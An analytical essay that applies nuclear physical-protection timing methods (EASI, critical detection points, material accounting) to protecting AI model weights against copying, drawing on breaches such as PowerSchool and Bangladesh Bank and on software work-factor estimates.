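# Delay, detection and response when the stolen thing is a copy: physical protection timing applied to AI model weights

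## How delay, detection and response protect a physical object

Physical protection is the branch of security engineering that deals with intruders who want to steal or wreck guarded objects, such as nuclear material, a weapon or a reactor's cooling pump. Engineers combine sensors, barriers and guards into a physical protection system, which they evaluate as a whole. Much of the published method comes from work on nuclear security by Sandia, a United States government laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues guidance to its member states. The method compares how long the intruder still needs to finish with how long guards need to arrive. If somebody has raised the alarm and the guards need less time than the intruder, they can step in before the theft or sabotage is complete.

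AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a much newer target. Producing them takes a long and expensive training run, but anyone who has the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model. The weights are stored in files, which for large models generally take up anywhere from hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, takes up two terabytes. Files this large take a noticeable time to send over a slow connection. Whether a comparison of two times can protect such a file depends on the assumptions behind the comparison, which become clear only when one works through the calculation.

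### Why delay before an alarm counts for nothing

The newest official definitions are in the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in July 2025. Detection begins when a sensor, a camera or a guard picks up something suspicious, and ends when someone has assessed the cause of the alarm. The probability of detection is therefore the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of assessment. If a fence sensor trips for 99 of 100 intruders but the operator wrongly attributes half of those alarms to foxes, the probability of detection is only about 0.5. Sandia's instructors, in the International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), also multiply by the probability that the signal reaches the operator correctly, and they keep a separate figure for the probability that the operator successfully alerts the guards.

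Delay is how long a barrier or task holds up the adversary. Response time runs from the first alarm until responders are in a position to stop the adversary, so it includes the time operators spend looking at a screen and calling for help, as well as the guards' travel time.

The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021) acknowledges that adversaries can eventually defeat any barrier, and states that only the delay after first detection helps the response. If a vault wall takes four hours to drill through and a vibration sensor picks up the drill in the first minute, the guards have nearly four hours to arrive. If the only sensor is a motion detector inside the vault, the four hours of drilling pass undetected and don't help the guards, who have only the seconds between the thief's entry and departure.

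A thick wall may deter some thieves from trying. The IAEA handbook lists deterrence among the aims of a protection system, but cautions that it is hard to measure and that a lack of attacks on a site does not prove that the site deters anyone. The timing calculation leaves deterrence out and assumes that the adversary has already decided to attack.

### The critical detection point

Suppose the guards at a site need 300 seconds to respond. An intruder has to get past a fence, a door and a vault, each with its own sensor. The fence sensor detects the intruder with probability 0.5, and if it does, the intruder still has 420 seconds of work ahead. The door sensor detects with probability 0.9 and leaves 330 seconds. The vault sensor also detects with probability 0.9 but leaves only 180 seconds.

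An alarm at the fence gives the guards two minutes to spare, and an alarm at the door gives them 30 seconds. An alarm at the vault comes two minutes too late. The door is therefore the critical detection point, the last point on the adversary's path at which an alarm still leaves more task time than response time. The probability of interruption is the probability that responders arrive before the adversary finishes. With fixed times, it equals the probability that at least one sensor detects the intruder at or before the critical detection point. For a path with K timely sensors, the IAEA handbook gives this formula:

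P(I) = 1 − [1 − P(D₁)] × [1 − P(D₂)] × … × [1 − P(D_K)]

Here that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, and the vault sensor does not affect it. The intruder succeeds only by getting past both the fence and door sensors undetected, which happens one time in 20 if the sensors fail independently.

Small changes in time can matter more than large changes in equipment. If the guards take 340 seconds instead of 300, the door alarm also comes too late, the critical detection point moves back to the fence, and the probability of interruption drops from 0.95 to 0.5. Replacing the vault sensor with a perfect one changes nothing, because its alarm still comes too late. With a 300-second response, adding 130 seconds' worth of steel behind the vault sensor would leave 310 seconds after a vault alarm, which makes that alarm timely and raises the probability of interruption to 0.995. The same steel outside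 the fence would add nothing, because no sensor covers that area.

### Sandia's EASI formula

The times intruders and guards take vary. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) described a probabilistic version of the calculation, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives the mathematics in an appendix.

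The calculation starts with the probability that the guards receive an alarm at all. This is the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of communication, meaning the chance that the message gets through to the response force:

P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

Next comes P(R|A), the chance that the guards arrive in time, given an alarm. Write tₐ for the time that the adversary still needs when the sensor goes off, and tᵣ for the response time. The guards are in time if tₐ − tᵣ is greater than zero. Bennett and Sasser treat both times as independent and normally distributed (they follow the bell curve), which is a fair approximation where each is the sum of many separate steps. The difference between them then also follows a bell curve, with

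μ = E(tₐ) − E(tᵣ) and σ² = var(tₐ) + var(tᵣ)

where E stands for the mean and var for the variance. To get the mean and variance of tₐ, the analyst adds up the means and variances of all the tasks that the adversary has yet to perform. The chance of arriving in time is the part of the curve that lies above zero:

P(R|A) = ∫₀^∞ [1/√(2πσ²)] exp[−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)] dx

That integral is awkward on a pocket calculator, which is presumably why EASI replaces it with an approximation:

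P(R|A) ≈ exp(1.7μ/σ) / [1 + exp(1.7μ/σ)]

The approximation stays within about one percentage point of the exact value. If the average margin μ is zero, the chance is one half. It climbs towards certainty as the margin grows in comparison with the uncertainty σ. For a path with n sensors, the complete formula is

P(I) = P(R|A₁)P(A₁) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ P(R|Aᵢ)P(Aᵢ) ∏ⱼ₌₁ⁱ⁻¹ [1 − P(Aⱼ)]

Each sensor contributes the chance that its alarm is the first to get through, multiplied by the chance that this alarm is early enough. Even a late alarm contributes a very small amount, because EASI has no sharp cut-off at a critical detection point.

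We now add uncertainty to the invented site. We assume that every message gets through and that the margin has a standard deviation σ of 60 seconds at each sensor.

| Sensor | Probability of detection | Task time left | Margin over a 300-second response | Chance that responders arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 420 s | +120 s | 0.97 |
| Door | 0.9 | 330 s | +30 s | 0.70 |
| Vault | 0.9 | 180 s | −120 s | 0.03 |

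The probability of interruption is now about 0.80 instead of 0.95, and nearly all of the drop comes from the door. A 30-second margin was as good as an hour when the times were fixed, but it fails three times in ten when they have a spread of a minute.

Bennett and Sasser work through a more sobering example. A saboteur breaks through a fence, crosses open ground under a television camera, forces a locked door, follows a corridor, forces a second locked door and reaches a vital component. The attack takes 10.6 minutes on average, and the guards need four minutes to respond. Both doors have sensors with a detection probability of 0.97, but the camera's is only 0.3, and nine in ten messages reach the guards. EASI calculates a 0.35 probability that the guards will interrupt the saboteur.

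The outer door's alarm goes off too late. Its sensor triggers when the door gives way, after the saboteur has spent three minutes on it. Only 3.6 minutes of work then remain, and the guards take four to respond. Bennett and Sasser try two remedies. Raising the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 lifts the result to 0.75, and cutting the response time from four minutes to two lifts it to 0.91. A third remedy follows from their numbers, though it is not in their report. If the outer door's sensor detected the first blow instead of the last, the formula would again give about 0.91 with the same door and guards, because the three minutes spent on the door would come after the alarm.

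In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath, two engineers from Texas A&M University, argue that EASI misrepresents performance because the user cannot estimate the uncertainty of the result. This is partly unfair, since EASI takes standard deviations for the times, but it uses a single number for each detection probability and produces a single number as its result. The engineers instead drew the detection probabilities at random from a distribution and simulated 100,000 attacks for each combination of strategies on a hypothetical research institute with a 700-second response time. Against an adversary who knew the most vulnerable path, the mean probability of interruption was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.06. With help from an insider who disabled both a detection element and a delay element, the mean fell to 0.73. The choice of a normal,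 Poisson or uniform distribution for the detection probabilities made little difference.

They also complain that EASI fixes the critical detection point at one layer for every attack. The 1978 formula has no such point, so the complaint fits the fixed-time shortcut better. Bennett acknowledged a more basic limitation from the start: the method is only as useful as the user's choice of attack sequences and the quality of the data. Those data come from performance tests where a site can run them, and otherwise from tests elsewhere, simulations or expert judgement, so a figure such as 0.95 can seem much more certain than the guesses behind it.

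### Ways in and ways out

EASI scores one path at a time, but an intruder can choose among many. The IAEA handbook illustrates this with a small site that has two ways through the perimeter (a gate and a fence) and four ways into the building (two doors and two walls), which makes eight paths. An analyst calculates the probability of interruption for each path and takes the lowest as the site's score, conservatively assuming that the adversary will find the weakest route.

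A saboteur's path ends at the target, because catching the saboteur afterward doesn't undo the damage. A thief's path continues until the stolen material leaves the site, since guards can still stop a thief who has picked up a container of plutonium but not yet escaped. The *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (2007), written by Sandia instructors for the International Training Course, therefore traces sabotage paths inward only and theft paths in both directions. Including the way out adds task time and may add sensors. It also requires much more analysis, because any way in can be combined with any way out, so the small site's eight paths become 64 round trips.

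The same instructors describe a "more conservative protection goal", which is to interrupt the thief before the target leaves its place. For this goal the analyst considers only the thief's path in, as for sabotage. The time the thief needs to get out is then held in reserve in case something goes wrong, whereas a site that relies on catching thieves at the fence has no such reserve.

A theft example in Bennett and Sasser allows a rough estimate of how much the thief's exit improves the chance of interruption. The thief breaks into a nuclear facility, takes material from an inner room and leaves across the outer fence, and the guards again need four minutes on average to respond. EASI gives a probability of interruption of 0.91 for the round trip. If the calculation ends when the inner door opens, the same formula and data give about 0.85. The difference comes mainly from the 3.5 minutes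 that the thief needs after the inner door opens, which give the guards more time to respond to earlier alarms. The sensors on the way out add little. One of them, a detector for nuclear material at the external door, has a detection probability of 0.65, but its alarm leaves the guards only a minute and a half.

This account fits insiders less well, because an employee may be allowed into the inner room, have the authority to wave a vehicle through the gate, and know which sensor is broken. For insiders, the IAEA recommends combining path analysis with scenario analysis, in which experts write a detailed attack plan and test the system against it.

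### Interruption and neutralization

Guards who arrive in time have interrupted the adversary, but they have not yet won. Neutralization means gaining control of the adversary, who surrenders, flees, or ends up captured or killed. The International Training Course defines the probability of neutralization as the chance of this outcome once interruption has happened, and multiplies the two probabilities to get the effectiveness of the whole system:

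P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

If the guards at the invented site won eight fights in ten, its effectiveness would be 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Analysts estimate the probability of neutralization from expert judgement, computer simulations and force-on-force exercises, which are mock battles between guards and a team playing the attackers. The estimate depends on the number of fighters, their weapons and training, and when they arrive, and it is much rougher than the timing calculation. Multiplying the two figures is also disputed. One objection, given in the IAEA handbook, is that the critical detection point usually lies at or near the target, so a simulated fight that starts there unrealistically assumes that nobody noticed the attackers earlier. In 2007, Sandia's instructors went further and called multiplying the two figures along a computed path "now-discredited", though they kept it for classroom exercises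 because full simulations took too long.

EASI models an attack only up to the point where responders interrupt the adversary. Bennett and Sasser assume that the first responders can at least delay the adversary until others arrive to end the attack. This is a modest assumption when armed responders confront an adversary in a corridor.

### What the method takes for granted

The IAEA's 2025 guidance excludes the assessment of computer security, except for attacks that combine a physical break-in with a cyber-attack, so the agency does not claim there that the same timing protects a file. Computer security has its own versions of the timing rule. But anyone applying the original reasoning to a new kind of target, such as model weights, has to check at least five claims it depends on.

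1. Taking the object removes it. The thief's gain is the owner's loss, so a stock check reveals the theft, and the thief has to carry the thing out past whatever guards the exit. The claim is false of any target that someone can obtain in full while the original stays on its shelf.

2. Barriers have a known minimum time. Testers can attack a sample door with the tools that they expect an adversary to bring, time the attempts and rely on the result. EASI strictly needs a mean and a spread, not a minimum, but these too have to hold from one attack to the next. The claim is false if a new technique can cut the time from hours to almost nothing without warning.

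3. Responders are fast relative to the attack. To test this, measure the response time and compare it with the task time that remains after the earliest alarm. If the attack is always the shorter of the two, no sensor on the path is timely, and with fixed times the probability of interruption is zero however good the sensors are.

4. Responders can reach the adversary. There is a person at some place where the guards can go, and their arrival there puts a stop to the attack. The claim is false if the attacker works from somewhere beyond their reach and has nobody on the site.

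5. Detection falls within the attack. The first alarm comes after the adversary has begun and before the adversary has finished. Records of past intrusions can settle whether this is so for a given kind of target, since they allow an investigator to compare the date of the first alarm with the date on which the intruder got what he came for. An alarm that comes after the last task leaves no remaining time to set against the response, and in the timing calculation it is worth no more than no alarm at all.

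## Theft that leaves the original in place

Stealing plutonium removes it from storage, so its absence reveals the theft. Police who find it can return it, and only one party can hold it at a time. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft. Recovering the stolen copy may not undo the theft, because other copies may exist, and any number of parties can hold the file at once.

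### Taking and copying

Here, having a thing means being able to use it in full. A thief who takes a thing has it instead of the owner, while a thief who copies it has it as well as the owner, so only copying increases the number of people who have it. A copyable asset is anything that an adversary can obtain in full while the owner still has it.

Under this definition, a thief who downloads an encrypted file without its key does not yet have a copy, because the thief cannot use it. A developer whose model weights leak can still serve its customers, but it has lost exclusivity. Somebody else can now run the model without the developer's restrictions, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

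Ransomware gangs often cause both kinds of harm in one attack by copying a company's records and then encrypting the originals. Good backups let the company restore its records, but the gang still has the copy.

### An empty shelf as an alarm

Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978) pairs the physical protection of nuclear material with a separate accounting system that measures how much material the plant has and tracks where it is. Sandia expected the accounts to help reveal both a single theft and a long diversion by an insider who removes a little at a time.

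The accountants' test is a subtraction:

M = B + R − S − E

B is the stock at the beginning of the period, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped, E is the stock the staff measure at the end, and M is the material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant begins a month with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 40 kg. It should then hold 520 kg. If the staff find 512 kg, M is 8 kg, roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

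Measurement errors make this alarm less reliable, because M can differ from zero even when nobody is stealing. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg, they are very unlikely to explain a shortfall of 8 kg. If the standard deviation is 5 kg, errors alone will produce a shortfall that large about one month in 18, and a patient insider can keep thefts within the range of error. The accounts are also slow, since staff measure the stock only at intervals. But they can reveal a theft that every sensor missed, unless the thief falsifies the books or leaves a convincing substitute on the shelf.

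The same subtraction cannot detect the copying of a file. The owner begins and ends the month with one file, so M is zero. A checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them, will also match. Both results stay the same however many times the file is stolen. A defender can meter the data leaving the network, but that meter is a sensor on the thief's path and has to catch the copy while it is moving, whereas a stocktake can find a loss weeks later.

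Perhaps the theft could leave some other mark. Computer scientists took up this idea from physical security in the 1970s under the name compromise recording. The designer makes sure that any theft leaves evidence, rather than making theft impossible. For example, a filing cabinet might have thin metal walls and a lock that nobody can pick. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, and the next person to use it will see the damage. This is enough protection for some secrets. An army that knows the enemy has read its plan of attack, for example, can draw up another.

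The nearest equivalent in a computer is a record of when somebody last opened each file, which the system reports to the file's owner. Designers in the 1970s rarely relied on such records because reading a file doesn't alter it, and an intruder who controls the system can often edit the record. A defender can make the log much harder to erase by sending it to a second machine that the intruder can't write to. But if a thief logs in under a legitimate name, the log will contain an accurate entry that looks like ordinary work.

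Something close to this happened to PowerSchool, an American company. Its student information system is the one most commonly used in United States schools, according to Langreo and Prothero (2025), in *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools*. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025) describes the attack. An intruder used a technical support subcontractor's credentials and set up a script that copied two database tables, one of students and one of educators. The schools' systems kept running normally. PowerSchool discovered the attack on 28 December 2024, when the thief emailed a ransom demand.

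The victim therefore learned of the theft from the thief. An extortionist has to announce the theft to get paid, but someone who wants to use the stolen data has good reason to keep quiet. A government or rival developer that stole model weights would presumably want to run the model, so the victim could not count on hearing from the thief.

### Paying for deletion

PowerSchool paid the ransom around January 2025 and declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, how much. In return it received assurances, which it passed on to its customers. The public broadcaster WPR reported that one Wisconsin school district told families the thief had deleted the data and that "no additional copies exist". In March, PowerSchool published the findings of CrowdStrike, the security firm it had hired, which had seen no evidence of anyone offering the data for sale or download.

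On 4 May 2025 the Toronto and Peel district school boards, among others, received emails demanding money to prevent the release of the same data. PowerSchool (2025) confirmed that samples matched the data copied in December. It said there had always been a risk that the thieves would keep the data "despite assurances and evidence that were provided to us".

There is a more general reason than one broken promise to think that nobody can verify deletion. A log or a video can show that somebody erased a file from a disk, but to show that no copy remains, it would have to cover every other disk the thief has used and everyone the thief has dealt with. The victim can't inspect any of those, so even an honest thief couldn't prove deletion. CrowdStrike's search of criminal markets had the same limit, since it couldn't find a copy that a thief kept at home without advertising it.

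Even when a contract requires a supplier to destroy a customer's data, the customer can be left unsure whether it has done so. The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Ransom paid to hackers over Sask. school data is 'no guarantee'* describes a Saskatchewan school division that had cancelled its PowerSchool subscriptions. The contract required PowerSchool to destroy the division's data and to send formal notice within five days of the request. In January 2024 the division asked for confirmation. PowerSchool replied in March that it had "decommissioned" the server, but gave no direct answer when the division asked when it would fully purge the data. That September an intruder began using a PowerSchool contractor's login.

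Victims still pay. In May 2026 Instructure, the company behind the Canvas learning platform, reached an agreement with the extortion group ShinyHunters, which claimed to have stolen 3.65 terabytes of data. Higher Ed Dive's *Canvas owner reaches 'agreement' with threat actors after data breach* reports that Instructure said the group had returned the data and supplied "shred logs" as confirmation of its destruction. Returning a copy, however, gives the victim something it already has.

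A gang's promise to delete stolen data may sometimes be believable, because a gang that wants future victims to pay benefits from a reputation for keeping its word. But Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, who was a cybersecurity adviser at the US Department of Education during the PowerSchool breach, told Higher Ed Dive that nobody can trust criminals to keep their word and refrain from extorting people further downstream. A gang's reputation may make deletion more likely, but it doesn't let the victim check that the data was deleted.

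Unlike stolen data, ransom money cannot be both returned and kept. A federal judge sentenced Matthew Lane, a student from Massachusetts, to four years in prison in October 2025 for extorting two companies, and PowerSchool confirmed to Global News (2025) that he was behind its breach. SecurityWeek reported that, according to court documents, Lane gave back roughly $160,000 of the money, while most of about $3 million remains unaccounted for.

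### Nobody can count the holders

Lane's other victim, a telecommunications company, asked him whether paying would end the threat of a leak. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, quotes his reply: "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now." The word "now" suggests that others may have had a copy earlier, and the company had no way to check that Lane's group held the only one.

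The PowerSchool record is no clearer about who held the data in May 2025. The Ontario commissioner attributes the new emails to the same threat actor, while PowerSchool refers only to "a threat actor" with matching samples. The sender could have been the original thief, an accomplice or someone who had obtained the data from either. This doubt would hardly matter for a stolen painting, because there is still only one painting no matter who has it.

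A stolen copy can also be duplicated quickly. At 200 megabytes a second, a realistic speed for an ordinary hard disk, copying two terabytes takes less than three hours. The chance of getting every copy deleted falls with each new holder. If five people have the file and each is 90 percent likely to delete it, independently of the others, the chance that all five delete it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The owner can't calculate this chance because they don't know how many people have the file.

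A court can order a known holder to delete a file and can punish disobedience, but it can do nothing about holders nobody has identified. Nhando (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in *Unmasking EdTech's Surveillance Infrastructure in the Age of AI* by concluding that no technical or legal mechanism can enforce deletion once data has spread.

Self-interest may limit how widely stolen model weights spread. A government that had stolen a rival's best model would probably not share it, and a company that shared one would lose its advantage. But this limit depends on the thief's motives and on how well the thief guards the copy, and the original owner controls neither.

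### Four thefts compared

It is tempting to conclude that digital theft breaks the physical model. Four cases show that this is the wrong dividing line.

In 1961 and 1962 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, photographed thousands of pages of secret documents for Britain and the United States and returned the originals. A stocktake would have found every page present. Once the film had left the country, nobody in Moscow could have recovered the contents by seizing a camera, and the number of originals no longer limited how many people could hold copies. The theft had these effects even though no computer was involved.

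In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent 35 fraudulent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account. The orders totaled about $951 million, but the New York bank carried out only five, worth $101 million, and blocked the rest. The thieves had also tampered with the software in Dhaka that recorded and printed transfers, which delayed discovery over a weekend. They could not hide the loss for long, because the New York bank's own records showed money leaving the account. A $20 million payment to Sri Lanka came back after a bank handling it queried a misspelled name. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos, and the authorities later returned about $15 million. Although the theft was digital, the reasoning used for physical theft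 still mostly applied, because the ledger prevented Bangladesh Bank and the thieves from both spending the same money.

A thief can copy a cryptographic key or password without its owner noticing, just as with Penkovsky's documents. Once the owner does notice, they can revoke the key or password and replace it. After the Canvas breach, Instructure revoked privileged credentials and access tokens for the affected systems and rotated its internal keys, according to The Hacker News' *Instructure Reaches Ransom Agreement with ShinyHunters to Stop 3.65TB Canvas Leak* (2026). It could do this without anyone's consent, however many people held the old keys. But it had to rely on the thieves' assurances about the messages and email addresses they had copied. Revoking a key only prevents future use, so a thief keeps anything they already took with it.

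Model weights can also be copied, but their owner can't disable a stolen copy, because it runs without contacting the developer for permission. A developer can cut off a customer who uses the model through its servers, but someone who has the file doesn't need those servers.

| Stolen thing | Digital | Copyable | Revocable | Does a stocktake reveal the theft? | What can a late response restore? |
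|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed paper secret | No | Yes | Rarely | No | Very little |
| Money from Bangladesh Bank | Yes | No | Payments can sometimes be reversed | Yes | Part of the money |
| Key or password | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | Control of the lock |
| Model weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | Very little |

The theft of a paper secret leaves its owner in the same position as the theft of model weights, while the theft of money leaves its owner in a quite different one, even though money and weights are both digital. So whatever the medium, when a thief can take a copy, the owner has no missing original to alert them. Whether the owner also loses the remedy depends on whether the stolen thing can be revoked. A key can be, but weights can't. Some paper secrets can also be revoked. An army can replace a stolen plan of attack, but it would have to rebuild its missiles to make a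 stolen missile manual useless.

Computers let a thief copy more material, and copy it faster. Penkovsky had to copy documents page by page, whereas the PowerSchool script copied the records of tens of millions of people. But even copying from paper set off no alarm and left the owner with no remedy.

### Why interruption has to come before completion

The International Training Course's stricter goal for theft treats the time the thief needs to leave as a safety margin. Theft of a copy is complete when a usable version exists somewhere beyond the owner's control. Moving the copy out of the network still takes time, which gives the defender a chance to stop it. Once the theft is complete, however, the defender can't fall back on finding and recovering what was stolen, as physical security ordinarily does.

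Once a thief has a complete copy, they can duplicate it faster than anyone can search for it, and the owner can't tell how many copies exist. So no later response can restore exclusivity unless the owner can make all the copies useless at once. If the asset is irrevocable, meaning the owner can't do this, a response has value only if it interrupts the theft before the copy is complete.

A simplified formula shows how much this changes. Let V be the value at stake and P(E), as before, the effectiveness of the protection system. Let r be the share of the loss that a later response can undo. Then, for an attack that the system may or may not stop,

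expected loss = V × [1 − P(E)] × (1 − r)

The hypothetical site in the previous section had an effectiveness of 0.76. If the police can usually recover half of what thieves take, r is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.12 V. If the target is a file of model weights and r is zero, the expected loss doubles to 0.24 V with the same guards and alarms. To get back to 0.12 V, the defender would have to raise the effectiveness to 0.88.

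We can put real numbers into the formula using the Bangladesh Bank theft, if we substitute the share of the money blocked for P(E). Blocking stopped about 89 percent of what the thieves tried to move. Of the $101 million that got through, about $35 million was recovered, so r was roughly 0.35 and the remaining loss was about $66 million. If the thieves had been copying something irrevocable in 35 pieces of the same value, the recovered $35 million would have been lost as well.

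"Only" is a little too strong. Police might seize the thief's computer before anybody duplicates the file. Lane sent the PowerSchool records to a server he leased in Ukraine, and if investigators had reached it within the hour, they might conceivably have recovered everything. But they could never have been sure, and an owner who isn't sure has to act as if a copy survives. A late alarm can also reduce the harm without undoing the theft. PowerSchool offered those affected two years of credit monitoring and identity protection, which helps people whose identity numbers were stolen but can't make those numbers secret again. Model developers also have ways to make a stolen copy less valuable. In the formula, r is therefore small but not zero.

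### What part of a copy is worth

In the argument so far, a copy is either complete or absent. But a defender who cuts the connection halfway through a transfer leaves the thief with half a file, and one objection is that half a file of model weights may be worthless. If so, stopping the transfer just before it finishes works as well as stopping it at the start, and the alarm can come late.

The value of a partial copy depends on the asset. A partial set of personal records is still valuable. The PowerSchool theft was limited to two tables, and a thief with only half of the student table could have threatened half of the students. Such records have no single critical detection point, because each minute sooner that the theft is interrupted protects more people.

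The value of part of a cryptographic key is less predictable. Half of a 128-bit key can't unlock anything by itself, but it is valuable because a wealthy attacker can use it to work out the rest. It cuts the number of possibilities left to try from 2¹²⁸, which is too many for anyone to search, to 2⁶⁴.

Model weights fall in between. A large language model computes each word of its answer by passing numbers through a long series of layers. The first half of the layers alone produces only intermediate numbers and no usable answer. A thief who wants to run the model but has only half the file therefore seems to have very little, which is the strongest point in favor of the objection.

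But a thief who still has access, or who finds another way in, can resume an interrupted transfer where it stopped, so the interruption helps much less if the defender fails to shut the intruder out. A thief with enough computing power might also replace the missing half by training new layers. Researchers have removed layers from openly available models and recovered much of the lost performance with further training, though they could choose which layers to remove and had the complete model to compare with. Rebuilding half of a frontier model without the original would be far harder, and it is unclear how much of the initial training cost the thief would save.

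The thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Someone who controls a machine inside the network can round each weight from 16 bits to four, a common technique for running models on cheaper computers. This reduces a two-terabyte file to about half a terabyte. The smaller model is usually somewhat worse than the original, but it is complete. The theft could therefore be finished when a defender has seen only a quarter of the expected volume leave.

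The fraction of the model's bytes that have left is a poor measure of how much the thief has gained. The cautious choice is to treat the theft as complete once the data taken equals the size of the smallest version of the model that a thief would find worth having, and to require the alarm and the response to come before then.

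## What a barrier's delay time means in software

A vault door has a delay time because cutting through it takes work that testers can time. Software barriers include firewalls, which filter the traffic entering or leaving a network; logins, which require proof of identity; and sandboxes, which limit what a program can access on the machine where it runs. To include any of these in the timing calculation, an analyst needs to know how long it will delay an intruder after an alarm. Nobody can supply a trustworthy number for most software barriers, though it is possible for a few.

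### Where the work can be calculated

In the 1970s computer scientists borrowed the term work factor from physical security. It means the effort needed to defeat a protection, where that effort can be calculated. For example, a password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who types a guess every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a program that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. The delay therefore depends on the attacker's guessing speed as well as on the password.

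Work factor helps the defender most when the barrier is strong encryption. A billion machines that each tried a billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key. Steel only delays a thief until guards can respond, but encryption this strong needs no guards or alarm behind it, provided that the method has no flaw that lets an attacker find the key or read the data much faster than by trying keys one by one.

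Encryption protects model weights only while they stay encrypted and the key is somewhere else. A server that runs the model needs the weights in usable form, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read the weights or the key without breaking the encryption. Some processors keep data encrypted even in memory. On those, an intruder would look for a flaw in the processor or the software around it.

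Attackers defeat most software protections through a flaw of this kind rather than by systematic guessing, so the computer scientists who borrowed the idea doubted that it suited computers. But Smith (2012), who wrote a textbook on information security, thinks the profession now has enough experience to apply work factor to a broader range of attacks. He concedes, though, that the figures for different types of vulnerability "often defy direct comparison". For example, guessing a key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both trial-and-error searches, but only the key has a known number of possibilities.

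### Finding a flaw and using it

An attacker who relies on a flaw must first find it and write an exploit, a program or procedure that uses the flaw to get in, and then run the exploit against the target. The search may take months, but the attacker can do much of it by installing the same firewall at home and attacking it there, where the target's sensors can't detect the work. The finished exploit may then run in seconds.

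Safecrackers can also prepare by buying the same model of safe and practicing on it to find the best place to drill. But on the day of the theft they still have to drill through the steel, and a vibration sensor can detect the drilling.

The contrast has exceptions. Some locks open in seconds for anyone who knows the trick, and some exploits fail so often that the attacker must make thousands of easily detected attempts on the live target. Even so, testers can give a minimum time for getting through a steel door, but nobody can give one for a firewall that may contain an undiscovered flaw.

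Suppose a team spends 180 days finding a flaw that the firewall's maker doesn't know about, and the resulting exploit takes ten seconds to run. The firewall's delay on the day of the attack is ten seconds. If the team uses the exploit against 20 organizations, the search averages nine days per victim, and each firewall's delay is still ten seconds. The team doesn't have to repeat the search for each firewall, whereas a thief would have to drill through each of 20 steel doors.

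Average times hide this problem. If one attacker in ten already has a working exploit and the others would each need 1,000 hours to get through, the average delay is about 900 hours. Yet the chance of responding in time is 0.9 whether responders take a minute or a month, because they would be in time for every attacker except the one with the exploit. EASI's bell curve describes such a barrier poorly, and the useful figure is the probability that an attacker can already get through.

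Adding barriers also affects delay differently in software. Two identical steel doors take roughly twice as long to drill as one, but an exploit that works on one firewall also works on an identical second one, so the second adds only a few seconds. Two different firewalls can add more protection. If one attacker in ten has an exploit for the first, one in ten has an exploit for the second, and the two are independent, only one in 100 can get through both without delay. That advantage shrinks if the two products share code, because a single flaw may then open both.

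### Schwartau's time-based security

In the late 1990s Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, proposed to judge networks by the same comparison of times that banks use for vaults. He called the approach time-based security, and its central rule is

P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds, D is the time until detection, and R is the time it takes to react and stop the attack. Subtracting D from both sides of P > D + R gives P − D > R, which is the physical timing rule for a single barrier with a single alarm.

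Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewelry store. Its window offers no protection time because one hammer blow breaks it. The alarm detects the break-in within a second, and the robbers assume the police need two minutes to respond. The robbers therefore have 121 seconds, and the owner can estimate how much jewelry they can grab in that time.

Schwartau then treats computer networks like the window. He sets P to zero because nobody knows how long network protections will hold. In Times Higher Education he goes further and calls protection "unmeasurable". With P at zero, no network can satisfy the rule, because detection and reaction always take time. He replaces the rule with an exposure time, E = D + R, during which he assumes the intruder can act freely.

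In Schwartau's worked example, a detection system notices the attack in ten seconds. It takes two minutes to notify somebody, five minutes for that person to reach a place where they can act, and two minutes to fix the problem. The exposure time is therefore nine minutes and ten seconds. Schwartau chose the five minutes partly to spare his audiences embarrassment, and he notes that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours.

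An exposure time helps estimate losses that grow steadily, such as stolen customer records. For model weights, the main question is whether a usable copy can leave before the exposure ends.

Setting P to zero is right for an attacker who already has a working exploit, but too pessimistic for other attackers, because a firewall may stop them altogether. It also gives a carefully maintained firewall and a neglected one the same score. Schwartau accepts this because he wants organizations to measure and shorten their detection and reaction times before they spend money on stronger protection.

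### Attempts to measure time to compromise

Some researchers have tried to measure what Schwartau considered unmeasurable. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which final-year computer engineering students attacked a network of 22 workstations at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden while other people used it for ordinary work. The researchers planted no flaws, and the students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not to the central file server.

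They wanted to measure effort rather than elapsed time, because a month in which nobody attacks a computer provides no evidence of its resistance. Effort includes the attacker's skill and money as well as working hours. The pilot was meant to explore, among other questions, how to combine these into one number.

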